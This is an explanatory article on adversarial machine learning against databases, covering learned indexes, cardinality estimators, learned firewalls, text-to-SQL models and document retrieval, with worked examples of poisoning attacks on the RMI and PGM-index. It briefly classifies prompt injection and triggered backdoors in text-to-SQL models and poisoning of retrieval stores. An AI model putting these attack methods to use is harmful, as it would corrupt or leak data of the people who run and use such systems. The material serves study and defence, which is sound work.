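# Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Databases and the Systems Built on Them

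## How a database answers a query and where machine learning enters

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make machine learning models fail and how to stop them. A database is an organised store of records, together with the software that adds, changes and retrieves them. The two subjects meet in three ways. First, some databases contain models that help to find or count records, and an attacker can target these models and try to slow them down, make them give wrong results or make them leak information. Second, companies put language models in front of their databases to turn questions into database commands, and an attacker who misleads the language model may reach the data through it. Third, an attacker can use a model or an automated search as a tool against a database's ordinary defences, whether or not the database contains a model.

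All of this is easier to follow with the normal working of a database in view. Take an online shop that keeps its orders in one table of 10,000 rows, four of which look like this:

| order_id | customer_id | placed_on | city | total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 17 | 2026-10-30 | Lille | 24.00 |
| 1002 | 42 | 2026-11-03 | Lyon | 61.50 |
| 1003 | 8 | 2026-11-03 | Nantes | 12.90 |
| 1004 | 42 | 2026-11-19 | Lyon | 35.00 |

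The owner of a café, customer 42, opens the shop's website and asks for all the café's orders to Lyon.

### From the question to SQL

The browser sends the request to the shop's web application, the program that runs the site. The application writes a command in SQL, the standard database query language:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 42 AND city = 'Lyon';
```

This command returns every column of the rows that meet both conditions. Normally a programmer writes it in advance, with gaps for the customer number and the city. A text-to-SQL model instead takes a question in ordinary language, usually with a description of the tables, and writes the SQL itself. A manager can then ask a question that wasn't planned for, such as which cities order less than they did in spring, but no programmer has checked the resulting command.

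SQL injection, an attack much older than learned databases, exploits the gaps in a prepared command. If the programmer fills a gap by pasting in the visitor's text, the database receives a single string with nothing to mark which characters came from the visitor. When that text contains the punctuation that ends a value in SQL, the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that is supposed to show each user only that user's own items. The injected text adds an alternative condition that is true of every row, so the database returns the whole table. Other injected text can change or delete records, or get around a password check.

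The standard defense against SQL injection is the parameterized query, in which the application sends the command with placeholders and sends the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as SQL. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2024) prefer this to removing suspicious characters from the input, which they call brittle and often possible to bypass. They point out that MySQL has offered parameterized queries since 2004, and that software makers still ship products with the flaw. Placeholders protect a command whose structure a programmer has fixed, but they help less when a language model writes the command, because the operator's instructions and the visitor's question both reach the model as text, with no enforced boundary between them.

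Many sites also put a web application firewall (WAF) between visitors and the application to block requests that look like attacks. MITRE rates WAFs as moderately effective against SQL injection, noting that they are useful when nobody can repair the application's code but can miss oddly formed requests and block harmless ones. A request containing the surname O'Reilly, for instance, might be blocked because SQL uses the apostrophe as punctuation.

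ModSecurity, a widely used open-source WAF, relies on a public collection of attack signatures called the Core Rule Set, 60 of which concern SQL injection. Each rule has a severity score, and the firewall blocks a request if the scores of the rules it matches add up to too high a total. People set these scores by hand, and adjusting the rules to each application is slow and prone to error, according to *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018). *ModSec-Learn* (2024) describes a learned request filter that keeps the existing rules but replaces their scores with weights fitted to example requests, so a rule that often matches a particular shop's normal traffic can count for less there. Detection of SQL injection improved by more than 45% over plain ModSecurity when both filters wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. In *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023), training also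 selects which rules to keep. This raised detection by up to 30% and allowed the filter to drop as many as half of the rules.

### Choosing a plan

The café owner's command now reaches the database. An SQL command states which rows the user wants, but not how to find them. *The Path of a Query*, from the manual of the popular open-source database PostgreSQL, describes the next steps. A parser checks the command's grammar. A rewriting step then replaces any views (stored queries that users can treat as tables) with the tables underneath. The optimizer, which PostgreSQL also calls the planner, compares sequences of steps that would produce the result and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. This sequence is the query plan, and the executor carries it out. Every candidate plan gives the same set of results, as PostgreSQL's *Planner/Optimizer* notes, so a bad choice slows the query but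 doesn't change the answer.

PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* shows the arithmetic on a test table with 10,000 rows, the same number as the shop's, stored on 358 disk pages. Reading the whole table has a cost of 458 units, made up of 358 for the pages, at 1 unit each, and 100 for the rows, at 0.01 each. If a condition keeps 7,000 of the rows, the optimizer still reads the whole table, and checking the condition on every row raises the cost to 483. If the condition keeps only 100 rows, the optimizer switches to an index, a separate structure that leads straight to the matching rows, and the cost falls to about 229. For a single row, the cost is about 8. The café has placed 100 of the shop's 10,000 orders, so the index is worth using.

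All of these choices depend on the cardinality estimate, which is the optimizer's guess at how many rows each step will return, made before anything has run. Databases usually derive it from histograms (compact summaries of how the values in a column are distributed) and simplifying assumptions. One common assumption is that columns are independent, but it often fails, as Lan, Bao and Peng (2021) note in *A Survey on Advancing the DBMS Query Optimizer*. In the shop's table, customer 42 accounts for 1% of the 10,000 orders and Lyon for 2%. If the columns were independent, 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2 rows would meet both conditions. But customer 42, the café, has all its orders delivered to Lyon, so the true count is 100. The usual measure of such a mistake is the Q-error, the larger of the true and estimated counts divided by the smaller. Here it is 100 / 2 = 50, while a perfect estimate would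 score 1.

On one small table the mistake does little harm, since the index is the better choice whether 2 rows match or 100. It matters more when the query joins the orders to a second table, such as one of deliveries. A nested loop plan searches the second table once for every order found, which is fast for two orders but may be slow for many. In the examples in PostgreSQL's manual, raising the number of matching rows from 10 to 100 makes the optimizer switch from a nested loop to a hash join, which loads one table into memory and checks the other against it. Errors also grow as one join feeds the next. Lan and colleagues cite the database researcher Guy Lohman's view that cost formulas are off by at most 30%, while cardinality estimates can easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

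A learned estimator replaces the histograms and assumptions with a model. Developers train it on the stored data, on past queries and their true row counts, or on both, and it can learn that customer 42 and Lyon tend to occur together. Better estimates do not always make queries faster, though. *SWatcher+* (Liu, Capol and colleagues, 2026) notes that many estimation errors leave the plan unchanged, and found that correcting only the single-table estimates, and not the join estimates, sometimes produced worse plans. A high Q-error is therefore weak evidence of a slow database unless someone has also timed the queries.

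The optimizer can only use indexes that exist, so somebody has to decide which ones to build. Each index takes up storage, and the database has to update it whenever a row changes. An index advisor examines a workload, meaning the queries a database receives over some period, and recommends indexes that would speed it up. Conventional advisors try combinations of possible indexes and use the optimizer to estimate how much work each query would take with them. The number of combinations soon becomes too large to search fully, so a learned advisor uses a model to predict which are promising. Some researchers train such models by trial and error, and others use language models. *AMAZe* (2025) combines several language-model agents and is meant to work without training on the database in question. *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (2026)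 tests language models as index advisors on a commercial product.

### Finding the rows

An index stores keys, the values that people look up, in sorted order, each with a pointer to its row. The most common kind is the B-tree, which dates from 1970. A search starts at the top node, compares the key with the boundaries stored there, and follows one branch down to the next node. With 100 branches per node, a search of 100 million records narrows to 1 million after one step, then to 10,000, then to 100, and reaches the record at the fourth step. When a node fills up, the database splits it so that every path from top to bottom stays the same length. The B-tree therefore guarantees that searching, inserting and deleting each take a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of keys, for any set of keys arriving in any order.

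Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, observed that a B-tree already behaves like a model, since it takes a key and returns an approximate position. A learned index makes the prediction with a fitted formula instead. The shop numbers its orders from 1,001 to 11,000 without gaps, so an order's rank, its position among all keys in sorted order, is simply its number minus 1,000. One subtraction replaces the walk down the tree. In general the predicted position is

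p = F(key) × N,

where N is the number of keys and F(key) is the model's estimate of the share of keys that are no larger than the one sought. Most real keys have gaps and clusters, so the prediction is usually a little off. When the index is built, the software runs the model on every stored key and records the largest error in each direction. If the model predicts rank 5,000 and has never been wrong by more than 20, a search of ranks 4,980 to 5,020 must find the key if it exists. One formula is rarely accurate enough for a large table, so Kraska and colleagues arranged models in a hierarchy, where the upper ones only select which lower one should make the prediction.

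Their first attempt, a small neural network run through the general-purpose software TensorFlow, was far too slow, taking about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction against roughly 300 for a B-tree search. Simple models compiled into lean code took about 30 nanoseconds, and the full design was up to 70% faster than well-tuned B-trees while using about a tenth of the memory. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) later compared three learned designs with strong conventional ones on four real datasets and confirmed that the learned ones can be faster when the data is held in memory and does not change.

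A learned index still returns the right row, because the nearby search corrects the prediction. But its speed is less certain, because it depends on how closely the keys follow a pattern the model can fit. The recorded error limits cover only the keys present when the software computed those limits.

### Searching documents by meaning

The executor now fetches the café's 100 orders and the application displays them. Some questions have no answer in any row, such as whether the owner may return an opened coffee machine. The shop keeps its returns policy in a document store, which a conventional search engine would search for matching words. A newer method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a model computes from pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for each passage in advance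 and one for the question when it arrives, then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. A search about getting money back can therefore return a passage that only mentions refunds. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages.

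### Training and retraining

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A learned index trains on keys and their ranks, an estimator may train on queries and their row counts, and a request filter trains on requests that someone has labelled harmless or malicious. The trained model describes the data as they were at the time of training. Inserting a key into a learned index raises the rank of every later key by one, so the fitted formula gradually goes out of date, whereas a B-tree adjusts with each insertion. Similarly, an estimator trained before the café opened will not reflect the link between customer 42 and Lyon.

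Models are usually retrained on recent data at regular intervals, but Liu and colleagues found little guidance on how long the interval should be. They first built a simple system to monitor estimators. It keeps a random sample of conditions from users' queries and tracks the true row count for each. When the 90th-percentile Q-error passes a threshold, it retrains the model on examples from that sample. In one setting, with a hundred data changes for every query, upkeep took 116 seconds and saved 66 seconds of query time compared with never retraining. Their improved system monitors only the conditions whose errors affect the plan, and corrects those estimates without waiting for the next retraining. With one of the three estimators they tried, it beat periodic retraining on 14 of 16 types of query, even when they chose the best retraining interval in hindsight.

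Both systems take their data from ordinary use, so users can influence the model. Customers change the data when they place orders and add to the workload when they run searches. Both actions affect what the next version of the model learns and, where errors trigger retraining, when it happens. Users cannot falsify the row count that the database records for a query, but they can choose which queries it runs and change the counts by placing orders. The shop assigns order numbers, so a customer cannot pick a key in that index, but could pick one in an index of usernames. In a document store, a new passage can appear in answers without retraining, as soon as the software has computed its embedding. An operator can keep unvetted rows and queries out of the training data, but the model then falls further behind the data it is supposed to describe.

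## How the attacks are classified

The shop's customers influence its models just by placing orders and running searches. *Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for identifying the attacks this allows. It covers only models inside the database, such as those in learned indexes and query optimizers, and compares each with the conventional part it replaces. The comparison is necessary because attackers can also slow down or spy on conventional databases, and the difference a model makes is often subtle.

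Schuster and colleagues trace the extra risk to two causes. The first is added information flow. An optimizer that learns from everyone's queries may handle one customer's search differently because of what another customer searched for last week. They compare such a shared model to a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs use at once. Attackers have long used caches to spy on other programs by timing how quickly data comes back.

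The other cause is the loss of worst-case guarantees, such as the B-tree's limit on the number of search steps. A learned index is often fast on real keys, but an attacker can look for keys that its model fits badly.

### From a learned component to the whole system

The framework covers three types of attack. An adversarial input causes a trained model to make a mistake. For a learned index, this could be a search for a key whose position the model predicts especially badly. Poisoning changes the data the model learns from. In training-data leakage, the attacker studies a trained model's behavior to find out about the data or queries it was trained on. Outsiders, who cannot use the database themselves, have fewer ways to attack, but they may still be able to tamper with data on its way into the database or watch a side channel, which is a signal the system gives off unintentionally, such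 as its response time.

An analyst can apply this classification to a particular database by finding the learned part, then the attacks that could work on it, and then each attack's effect on the whole system. If the shop keeps its customers' usernames in a learned index, the learned part is a model trained on all the usernames to predict each one's rank. Anyone can register new usernames, which makes poisoning possible, and every login triggers a search, which allows adversarial inputs. If some usernames take longer to find than others, the response times may also leak information about other customers' usernames.

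An attack's effect on the whole system can differ greatly from its effect on the model. A wrong prediction from a learned index only delays the customer's result, but one from a learned request filter may let a malicious request reach the database.

Schuster and colleagues tabulated their findings by component type and attack type, and built working attacks for three of the vulnerabilities. They poisoned ALEX, a learned index that accepts insertions, so that its memory use grew exponentially and it crashed within seconds. They also extracted information about past queries from the learned query optimizer Bao, and timed searches for their own keys in another learned index, the PGM-index, to learn how other users' keys were distributed. They conclude that adversarial machine learning is a universal threat to learned database components, and that some leakage is unavoidable when several parties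 share a component. The three attacks are good evidence for the components they targeted, but the conclusion rests on analysis for the others.

The table excludes adversarial inputs to query optimizers. An attacker who can send any query has simpler ways to waste the database's time, such as joining several large tables, and a bad plan mostly slows the attacker's own query. Conventional optimizers are also easy to mislead, for instance with a query on two linked columns, such as the one for the café's orders to Lyon. The case for the exclusion is weaker on a website where visitors can only supply values for prepared commands. A visitor who cannot write a slow query might still find a value that makes the optimizer choose a very slow plan.

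### Why textbook attacks need adapting

Researchers developed many of the standard attacks on image classifiers. The attacker changes an image slightly, sees how the classifier's output changes, and repeats this until the classifier errs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts, even when the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

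An attacker on a database usually cannot see the model's output. A search for the café's orders returns the orders, but not the predicted rank or the cardinality estimate. Someone with direct access to PostgreSQL can display the estimates with its EXPLAIN command, but a visitor to the website can only time the response. A black-box attacker on a database therefore often has less information than the one Vassilev and colleagues describe, who can send inputs to a model and receive its predictions.

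The attacker also has only indirect control over what the model receives. For example, someone using an application may choose only a city, while the optimizer receives a whole SQL command that the application and the database have already processed. Unlike an image, an SQL command may not run at all after a slight change. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies that met the same difficulty when methods designed for continuous data, such as images, produced examples that were not feasible in practice.

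The attacker also cannot set the labels, which are the correct answers that a model learns to reproduce. Someone poisoning an image classifier might add a picture of a cat labelled as a dog, but a database computes its own labels by counting rows or sorting keys. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning. Learned indexes are unusual because a single insertion may change thousands of labels while leaving them all correct. For example, a customer who registers a username near the start of the alphabet changes the rank, which is the label, of almost every other username.

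Attackers can get around some of these obstacles by training a substitute model, designing the attack against it, and relying on the attack to work on the real model too. *PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2024) uses this method to poison cardinality estimators whose internals the attacker cannot see, with poisoning queries that resemble the normal workload. Request filters are closer to the textbook case, since the attacker can often tell whether the filter blocked a request.

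Attackers outside the laboratory may use none of these methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple edits such as cropping, masking or blurring images. In *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself* (Theobald, 2026), Eisenhofer, who worked on the framework with Schuster, says that attackers rarely target models directly in practice, and that security researchers often study models in isolation even though the models are parts of larger systems.

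### The NIST, MITRE and OWASP schemes

In NIST's taxonomy for AI systems in general, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive systems, which would include learned indexes, estimators and request filters, from generative ones such as text-to-SQL models. An attacker may want to disrupt a service (availability), make it produce wrong outputs (integrity) or obtain protected information (privacy). For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

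These goals are useful for classifying attacks on databases, but the same attack can fall under different goals depending on whether the model or the whole system is considered. For example, misleading a learned index violates the integrity of its predictions, but users only see slower queries, which is a loss of availability.

Algorithmic complexity attacks, which use valid operations to push a data structure into its slowest or most memory-intensive behaviour, fit the NIST categories less well. The closest category is the energy-latency attack, which researchers developed for neural networks that process images and language. Such an attack makes the model itself do more work. In a learned index, however, prediction usually takes about the same time for every key, and the extra work comes from searching or reorganising the structure around the model.

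Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, but an attack through a text-to-SQL model involves both fields. Misleading the model belongs to adversarial machine learning, while the harm depends on ordinary database permissions, such as whether the account that runs the SQL may delete rows. Their taxonomy covers the start of such an attack well. They trace prompt injection to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, a flaw they compare to the one behind SQL injection, and they warn about applications that execute a model's output without human supervision. But their index lists the compromise of connected resources only under privacy, even though an attacker who reaches a database might also change its records.

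MITRE maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses that includes SQL injection. It also maintains ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, with mitigations and case studies. ATLAS groups the techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at that stage of the attack. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), MITRE added a rating in September 2025 for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. A technique is rated "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, and "demonstrated" is a higher rating. Schuster and colleagues' three attacks would count as feasible.

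ATLAS has grown quickly, from 66 techniques that September to 84 in November, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes further work on language models and agents (models that can take actions by themselves). It also mentions exercises in which defenders imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. This work is useful to a company with a language model in front of its database, but an attack on a learned index would have to go under a general heading such as training data poisoning.

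The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications that use language models. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and includes data and model poisoning, as well as weaknesses in the embeddings used for document search. Two other entries describe problems that can let a misled text-to-SQL model damage a database. "Improper output handling" would cover an application that runs the model's SQL without checking it, and "excessive agency" would cover a model with more permissions than its task requires. OWASP has a separate list for agents. Neither list is meant for learned indexes or estimators, which usually involve no language model.

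For document stores, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme that sorts attacks by where the attacker first acts: on the stored documents, on the retrieval step, on the retrieved text as the model reads it, or on the system's answers in order to extract private information. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 study attacks that begin with the stored documents. The survey also distinguishes attacks on questions or records the attacker knows in advance from attacks with a broader aim, such as changing the answers to any future question about a company. Of the same 64 papers, 31 study the broader attacks, but only 2 of the 56 defense papers address them. These figures show what researchers study, which may differ from what attackers do.

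### The attack families side by side

The names of attacks can be misleading. *PACE* attacks cardinality estimators through queries, whereas *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* (2025) attacks them through the stored data and uses a term that usually refers to attacks on data structures. The table below therefore classifies attacks by target, time, access and goal. It lists goals for the whole system, so an attack that worsens an index's predictions counts as an attack on its speed. Knowing the system's internals often makes an attack more effective, even where the table does not list this knowledge as necessary.

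| Attack family | Target | Time of attack | Access needed | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a learned index before it is built | The model that predicts ranks | Before training | Ability to add keys, usually with knowledge of the existing ones | Slower searches (availability) |
| Crafted insertions and queries | A learned index in use | During operation | Ability to insert or look up keys | Exhausted memory or processor time (availability) |
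| Poisoning the workload or data | Cardinality estimators, query optimizers and index advisors | Before training or retraining | Ability to run queries or change stored data | Slow plans or unhelpful indexes (availability) |
| Inferring private data | Shared learned components and services that answer aggregate questions | During operation | Ability to send queries and see the answers or response times | Information about other people's records, keys or queries (privacy) |
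| Automated rewriting of SQL injections | Web application firewalls | During operation | Ability to send requests and see whether the filter blocks them | An injection that passes as harmless (integrity of the filter) |
| Prompt injection | Language models that query databases | During operation | A chat with the model, or the ability to write text it will read | Unauthorised reading or changing of data (privacy, integrity), or costly queries (availability) |
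| Backdoors | Text-to-SQL models | Planted in training, triggered in use | Control of some training data or of the model, and a way to get the trigger into a question | Harmful SQL that appears only with the trigger (integrity, privacy) |
| Poisoning a document store | Retrieval-augmented generation | Before retrieval | Ability to add or edit documents | False answers (integrity) or refusals to answer (availability) |

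## Poisoning a learned index before it is built

Operators usually build a learned index in one pass over a fixed set of keys, and rebuild it when the data has changed enough. An attacker who can add keys before that pass can make the finished index slower or larger, though queries still return the right rows. The model under attack is often a straight line, so researchers have worked out how much damage a given number of added keys can do.

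### A line through keys and ranks

Sort the n keys from smallest to largest and call them x₁ to xₙ, so that the rank of xᵢ is i. The index predicts the rank of a key x as w·x + b, where w is the slope of the line and b its intercept. There are two common ways to choose the line. Least squares minimises the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (w·xᵢ + b − i)²,

which keeps the typical error small but allows a few large ones. The alternative is to minimise the maximum error,

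E = max |w·xᵢ + b − i|,

which gives a firm limit on how far the search must go from the predicted position.

An attacker poisoning an ordinary regression can put a new point anywhere, and the other points don't move. In a learned index, the attacker chooses only the key, but inserting it raises the rank of every larger key by one. A key inserted in the middle of a million others therefore moves half a million points. The line then has to fit a step in the data, and inserting several keys close together makes that step taller.

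### A worked example

*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) illustrates the effect with seven keys: 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39. The line with the smallest maximum error can be found by hand. A line from the first point (key 1, rank 1) to the last (key 39, rank 7) has a slope of 6/38. At key 15 its height is 1 + 14 × 6/38 = 3.21, but the true rank is 2, so the line is 1.21 too high. All the other points lie on or below the line, with smaller gaps. Lowering the line by half of 1.21 gives a maximum error of about 0.61, which occurs at keys 1, 15 and 39. No other line does better, because reducing the error at both ends would mean raising the line there, which would also raise it at key 15, where it is already too high.

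Now the attacker adds keys 33 and 34. Keys 37 and 39 move up to ranks 8 and 9, while key 32 keeps rank 5. The line from the first point to the last has a slope of 8/38 and reaches 1 + 31 × 8/38 = 7.53 at key 32, which is 2.53 too high. The maximum error is half of that, 1.26, roughly double what it was before.

| Key | Rank before | Best line before | Error before | Rank after | Best line after | Error after |
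|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1 | −0.26 | 1.26 |
| 15 | 2 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 2 | 2.68 | 0.68 |
| 17 | 3 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 3 | 3.11 | 0.11 |
| 21 | 4 | 3.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 3.95 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.29 | 0.29 | 5 | 6.26 | 1.26 |
| 33 (added) | – | – | – | 6 | 6.47 | 0.47 |
| 34 (added) | – | – | – | 7 | 6.68 | 0.32 |
| 37 | 6 | 6.08 | 0.08 | 8 | 7.32 | 0.68 |
| 39 | 7 | 6.39 | 0.61 | 9 | 7.74 | 1.26 |

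Suppose the index allows a maximum error of 1. One line was enough for the original keys, but the index now needs two: one for the keys up to 34 and another for 37 and 39.

An attacker who always adds the single most damaging key would miss this pair, because 33 or 34 alone raises the maximum error only to about 0.86, while the best single addition, such as 19, raises it to 0.90.

### The first attack, on the recursive model index

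*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of poisoning attacks on learned indexes. The attacks target the recursive model index (RMI), a hierarchy of models that Kraska and colleagues proposed. In the version attacked, a neural network at the top sends each search to one of many least-squares lines, each covering the same number of consecutive keys.

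The simplest version of the attack adds one poison key to data fitted by a single line. Refitting the line for every unused value between the smallest and largest keys would take too long on a big table. But in every experiment, the most damaging position within a gap between two existing keys was at one of its edges, so the attacker needs to test at most two values per gap. Running totals make each test quick, and the work grows in proportion to the number of keys. To add more poison keys, the attack uses a greedy method, repeating the search and keeping the most damaging key each time.

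For the full RMI, the attacker must also decide how to divide the poison keys among the lines. The attack first gives each line the same number, then moves poison keys between neighbouring lines as long as this noticeably raises the average error. No line may receive more than two or three times the average number, because a very crowded line might attract attention. The attack does not target the neural network and assumes it still picks the right line.

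On synthetic keys with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large, the mean squared error rose by up to 300 times for the RMI and up to 3,000 times for individual lines. The effect on real data was smaller. Kornaropoulos and colleagues used 5,300 distinct salaries of county employees in Miami-Dade, Florida, and the latitudes of about 303,000 schools. Adding poison keys equal to 5% to 20% of the number of legitimate keys increased the RMI's error by between 4 and 24 times.

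These figures are weak evidence of how much poisoning slows lookups. The team did not time any, because the fast code behind the original RMI results was not public. A 300-fold increase in squared error is about a 17-fold increase in typical distance (√300 ≈ 17). Binary search needs only about four more steps to cover a range 17 times as wide, because each step halves the range. The ratios also depend heavily on the error before poisoning. Evenly spread keys fit a line almost perfectly, so even a modest error after poisoning is a large multiple of the original. A single line fits normally distributed keys poorly even before poisoning, and its error rose by at most 8 times.

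### From prediction errors to lookup times

In *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures* (2022), Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein ran the same greedy attack and measured lookup times. They generated 1,000 keys, added between 1% and 20% poison, and compared six kinds of regression and two complete indexes. Simple least squares slowed down the most. Methods that minimise the logarithm of the error slowed down much less, probably because the logarithm better matches the real search time, which grows slowly as the error increases. The PGM-index became up to 1.3 times slower, while ALEX showed no significant slowdown, perhaps because it leaves gaps between its stored keys.

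However, a test with a thousand keys is very small. The whole array fits in a processor's fastest memory, whereas a lookup in a large database spends much of its time fetching data from slower memory. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which regression methods are fragile than of how much a production index would slow down.

### The most damaging keys

The greedy attack worked in practice, but nobody had shown how close it came to the worst case. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, settled much of this for least squares. The error of the best line has an exact formula, which can be written as

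MSE = V × (1 − ρ²),

where V is the variance of the ranks and ρ is the correlation between keys and ranks. The ranks of m keys are always 1 to m, so V is always (m² − 1)/12, whichever keys the attacker picks. The attacker's choice affects only the correlation. In the seven-key example, adding 33 and 34 raises V from 4 to 6.67 and lowers ρ² from 0.954 to 0.902, so the mean squared error rises from 0.19 to 0.66.

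Moving a poison key within a gap does not change any key's rank. Sato and colleagues proved that, as the key moves across the gap, the error either rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises. The most damaging single key is therefore next to a legitimate one, as Kornaropoulos and colleagues had assumed. In the most damaging set of several poison keys, each is next to a legitimate key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other poison keys.

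The greedy method is not always optimal when it adds more than one key. With the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, it adds 12 and then 10, but adding 37 and 38 increases the error more. The difference is usually small. The team calculated an upper limit on the error any attack can cause. On sets of 1,000 keys, this limit was about 1.03 times the error from the greedy attack on average, and at most 1.25 times. They also tried placing the added keys in up to three clusters, one at each end of the key range and one in between. This matched the optimum in all 3,000 small cases where they could compute it, though they later constructed exceptions.

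With 20% poison, lookups through a single line over 1,000 keys took up to 1.6 times as long, while randomly chosen keys made almost no difference. A complete index has many lines, and its lookups include other steps that take time. When the same team later timed the original RMI attack on full datasets of 200 million keys or more, RMI lookups took at most 1.04 times as long. The practical harm was much smaller than the increases in squared error had suggested.

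### Making the PGM-index larger

The PGM-index is designed to prevent large prediction errors. The operator sets a tolerance, ε, and the software extends each line over as many consecutive keys as it can while keeping every prediction within ε of the key's true rank, then starts a new one. This produces the fewest possible lines, called segments. Further layers of lines, built the same way, lead each search to the right segment. The design guarantees a worst-case search time but does not prevent the timing leaks that Schuster and colleagues found. The search engine Manticore Search and the database Infinity both use versions of the PGM-index.

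Poisoning cannot push the error past ε, because the software starts another segment instead. But every segment takes up memory, so the attacker can try to force the index to use as many segments as possible. Sato and colleagues developed their attack, PGM-Attack, by solving three problems, each building on the one before.

The attack on a single line places a fixed number of poison keys where they raise the line's maximum error the most. As with least squares, some optimal placement always has every poison key next to a legitimate key or connected to one through other poison keys. A simpler method is to put all the poison keys in one run of consecutive values, skipping any already taken. In 9,000 tests with 100 legitimate keys each, the best such run was provably optimal in 8,994. Each poison key added about 0.4 ranks to the maximum error.

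The next problem was making a segment cover as few legitimate keys as possible. A segment ends when its error would exceed ε, so keys that raise the error quickly end it early. Placing 2ε + 1 poison keys (257 when ε = 128) right after a segment's first key usually leaves that key as the only legitimate one in the segment. The ranks climb steeply through the poison keys, so a line that stays within ε of them is far too high at the next legitimate key, unless that key is very near.

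The last problem was to spread the poison over the whole dataset. Shortening one segment changes where all the later ones begin, and trying every combination is impossible with hundreds of millions of keys. PGM-Attack works from left to right instead. For each segment it tries ten amounts of poison, from none to 2ε + 1 keys, and picks the one with the lowest value of

C + θ × λ,

where C is the number of legitimate keys the segment still covers, λ is the number of poison keys used, and θ is a price per poison key. The attack raises the price when it is using up its supply too fast and lowers it when it is using too little.

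To judge the result, the team needed an upper limit on the number of segments any attack could create. A new key can add at most one segment, because the software can always split an existing segment at that key. For Amzn, a test dataset of 800 million keys, this would allow 80 million extra segments with 10% poison, which is far too loose a limit to be useful. The team found a tighter one by letting the attacker repeat keys and making the index use slopes fixed in advance. These changes cannot lower the maximum number of segments, so the maximum under the changed rules is also a limit on the real attack. For Amzn this limit is 1.23 million segments, and PGM-Attack reached 670,000. Across all the datasets, PGM-Attack achieved at least 52% of the limit, and therefore at least 52% of the optimum. The true share may be higher, because the limit may still be too loose.

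### What happened to size and speed

The table shows results for six standard benchmark datasets with ε = 128 and 10% poison. The numbers in brackets compare the poisoned PGM-index with the original. The B+-tree, a common form of B-tree, indexed the same poisoned data.

| Dataset | Legitimate keys | PGM-index size, MB | B+-tree size, MB | PGM-index lookup, µs | B+-tree lookup, µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
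| Amzn | 800 million | 10.5 (2.50×) | 62.3 | 0.96 (1.20×) | 0.95 |
| Osmc | 800 million | 15.7 (1.51×) | 62.3 | 1.03 (1.12×) | 0.93 |
| Face | 200 million | 5.9 (1.46×) | 15.6 | 0.78 (1.02×) | 0.80 |
| YCSB | 200 million | 1.2 (120×) | 15.6 | 0.79 (1.22×) | 0.80 |
| Longitudes | 200 million | 1.4 (6.73×) | 15.6 | 0.85 (1.10×) | 0.80 |
| Longlat | 200 million | 2.2 (2.37×) | 15.6 | 0.85 (1.01×) | 0.80 |

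The PGM-index grew by a factor of 1.46 to 120, and lookups became at most 1.22 times slower. The B+-tree grew by about 10%, in line with the number of added keys, and its lookup times barely changed. Yet the poisoned PGM-index was still 2.6 to 13 times smaller than the B+-tree across all six datasets.

The attack did, however, eliminate the PGM-index's clear speed lead on Amzn (about 0.80 µs against 0.96 before the attack) and YCSB (0.65 against 0.80). On the other four datasets, the two indexes had similar speeds before the attack. Afterwards, the PGM-index was slightly faster on one and up to 11% slower on the other three.

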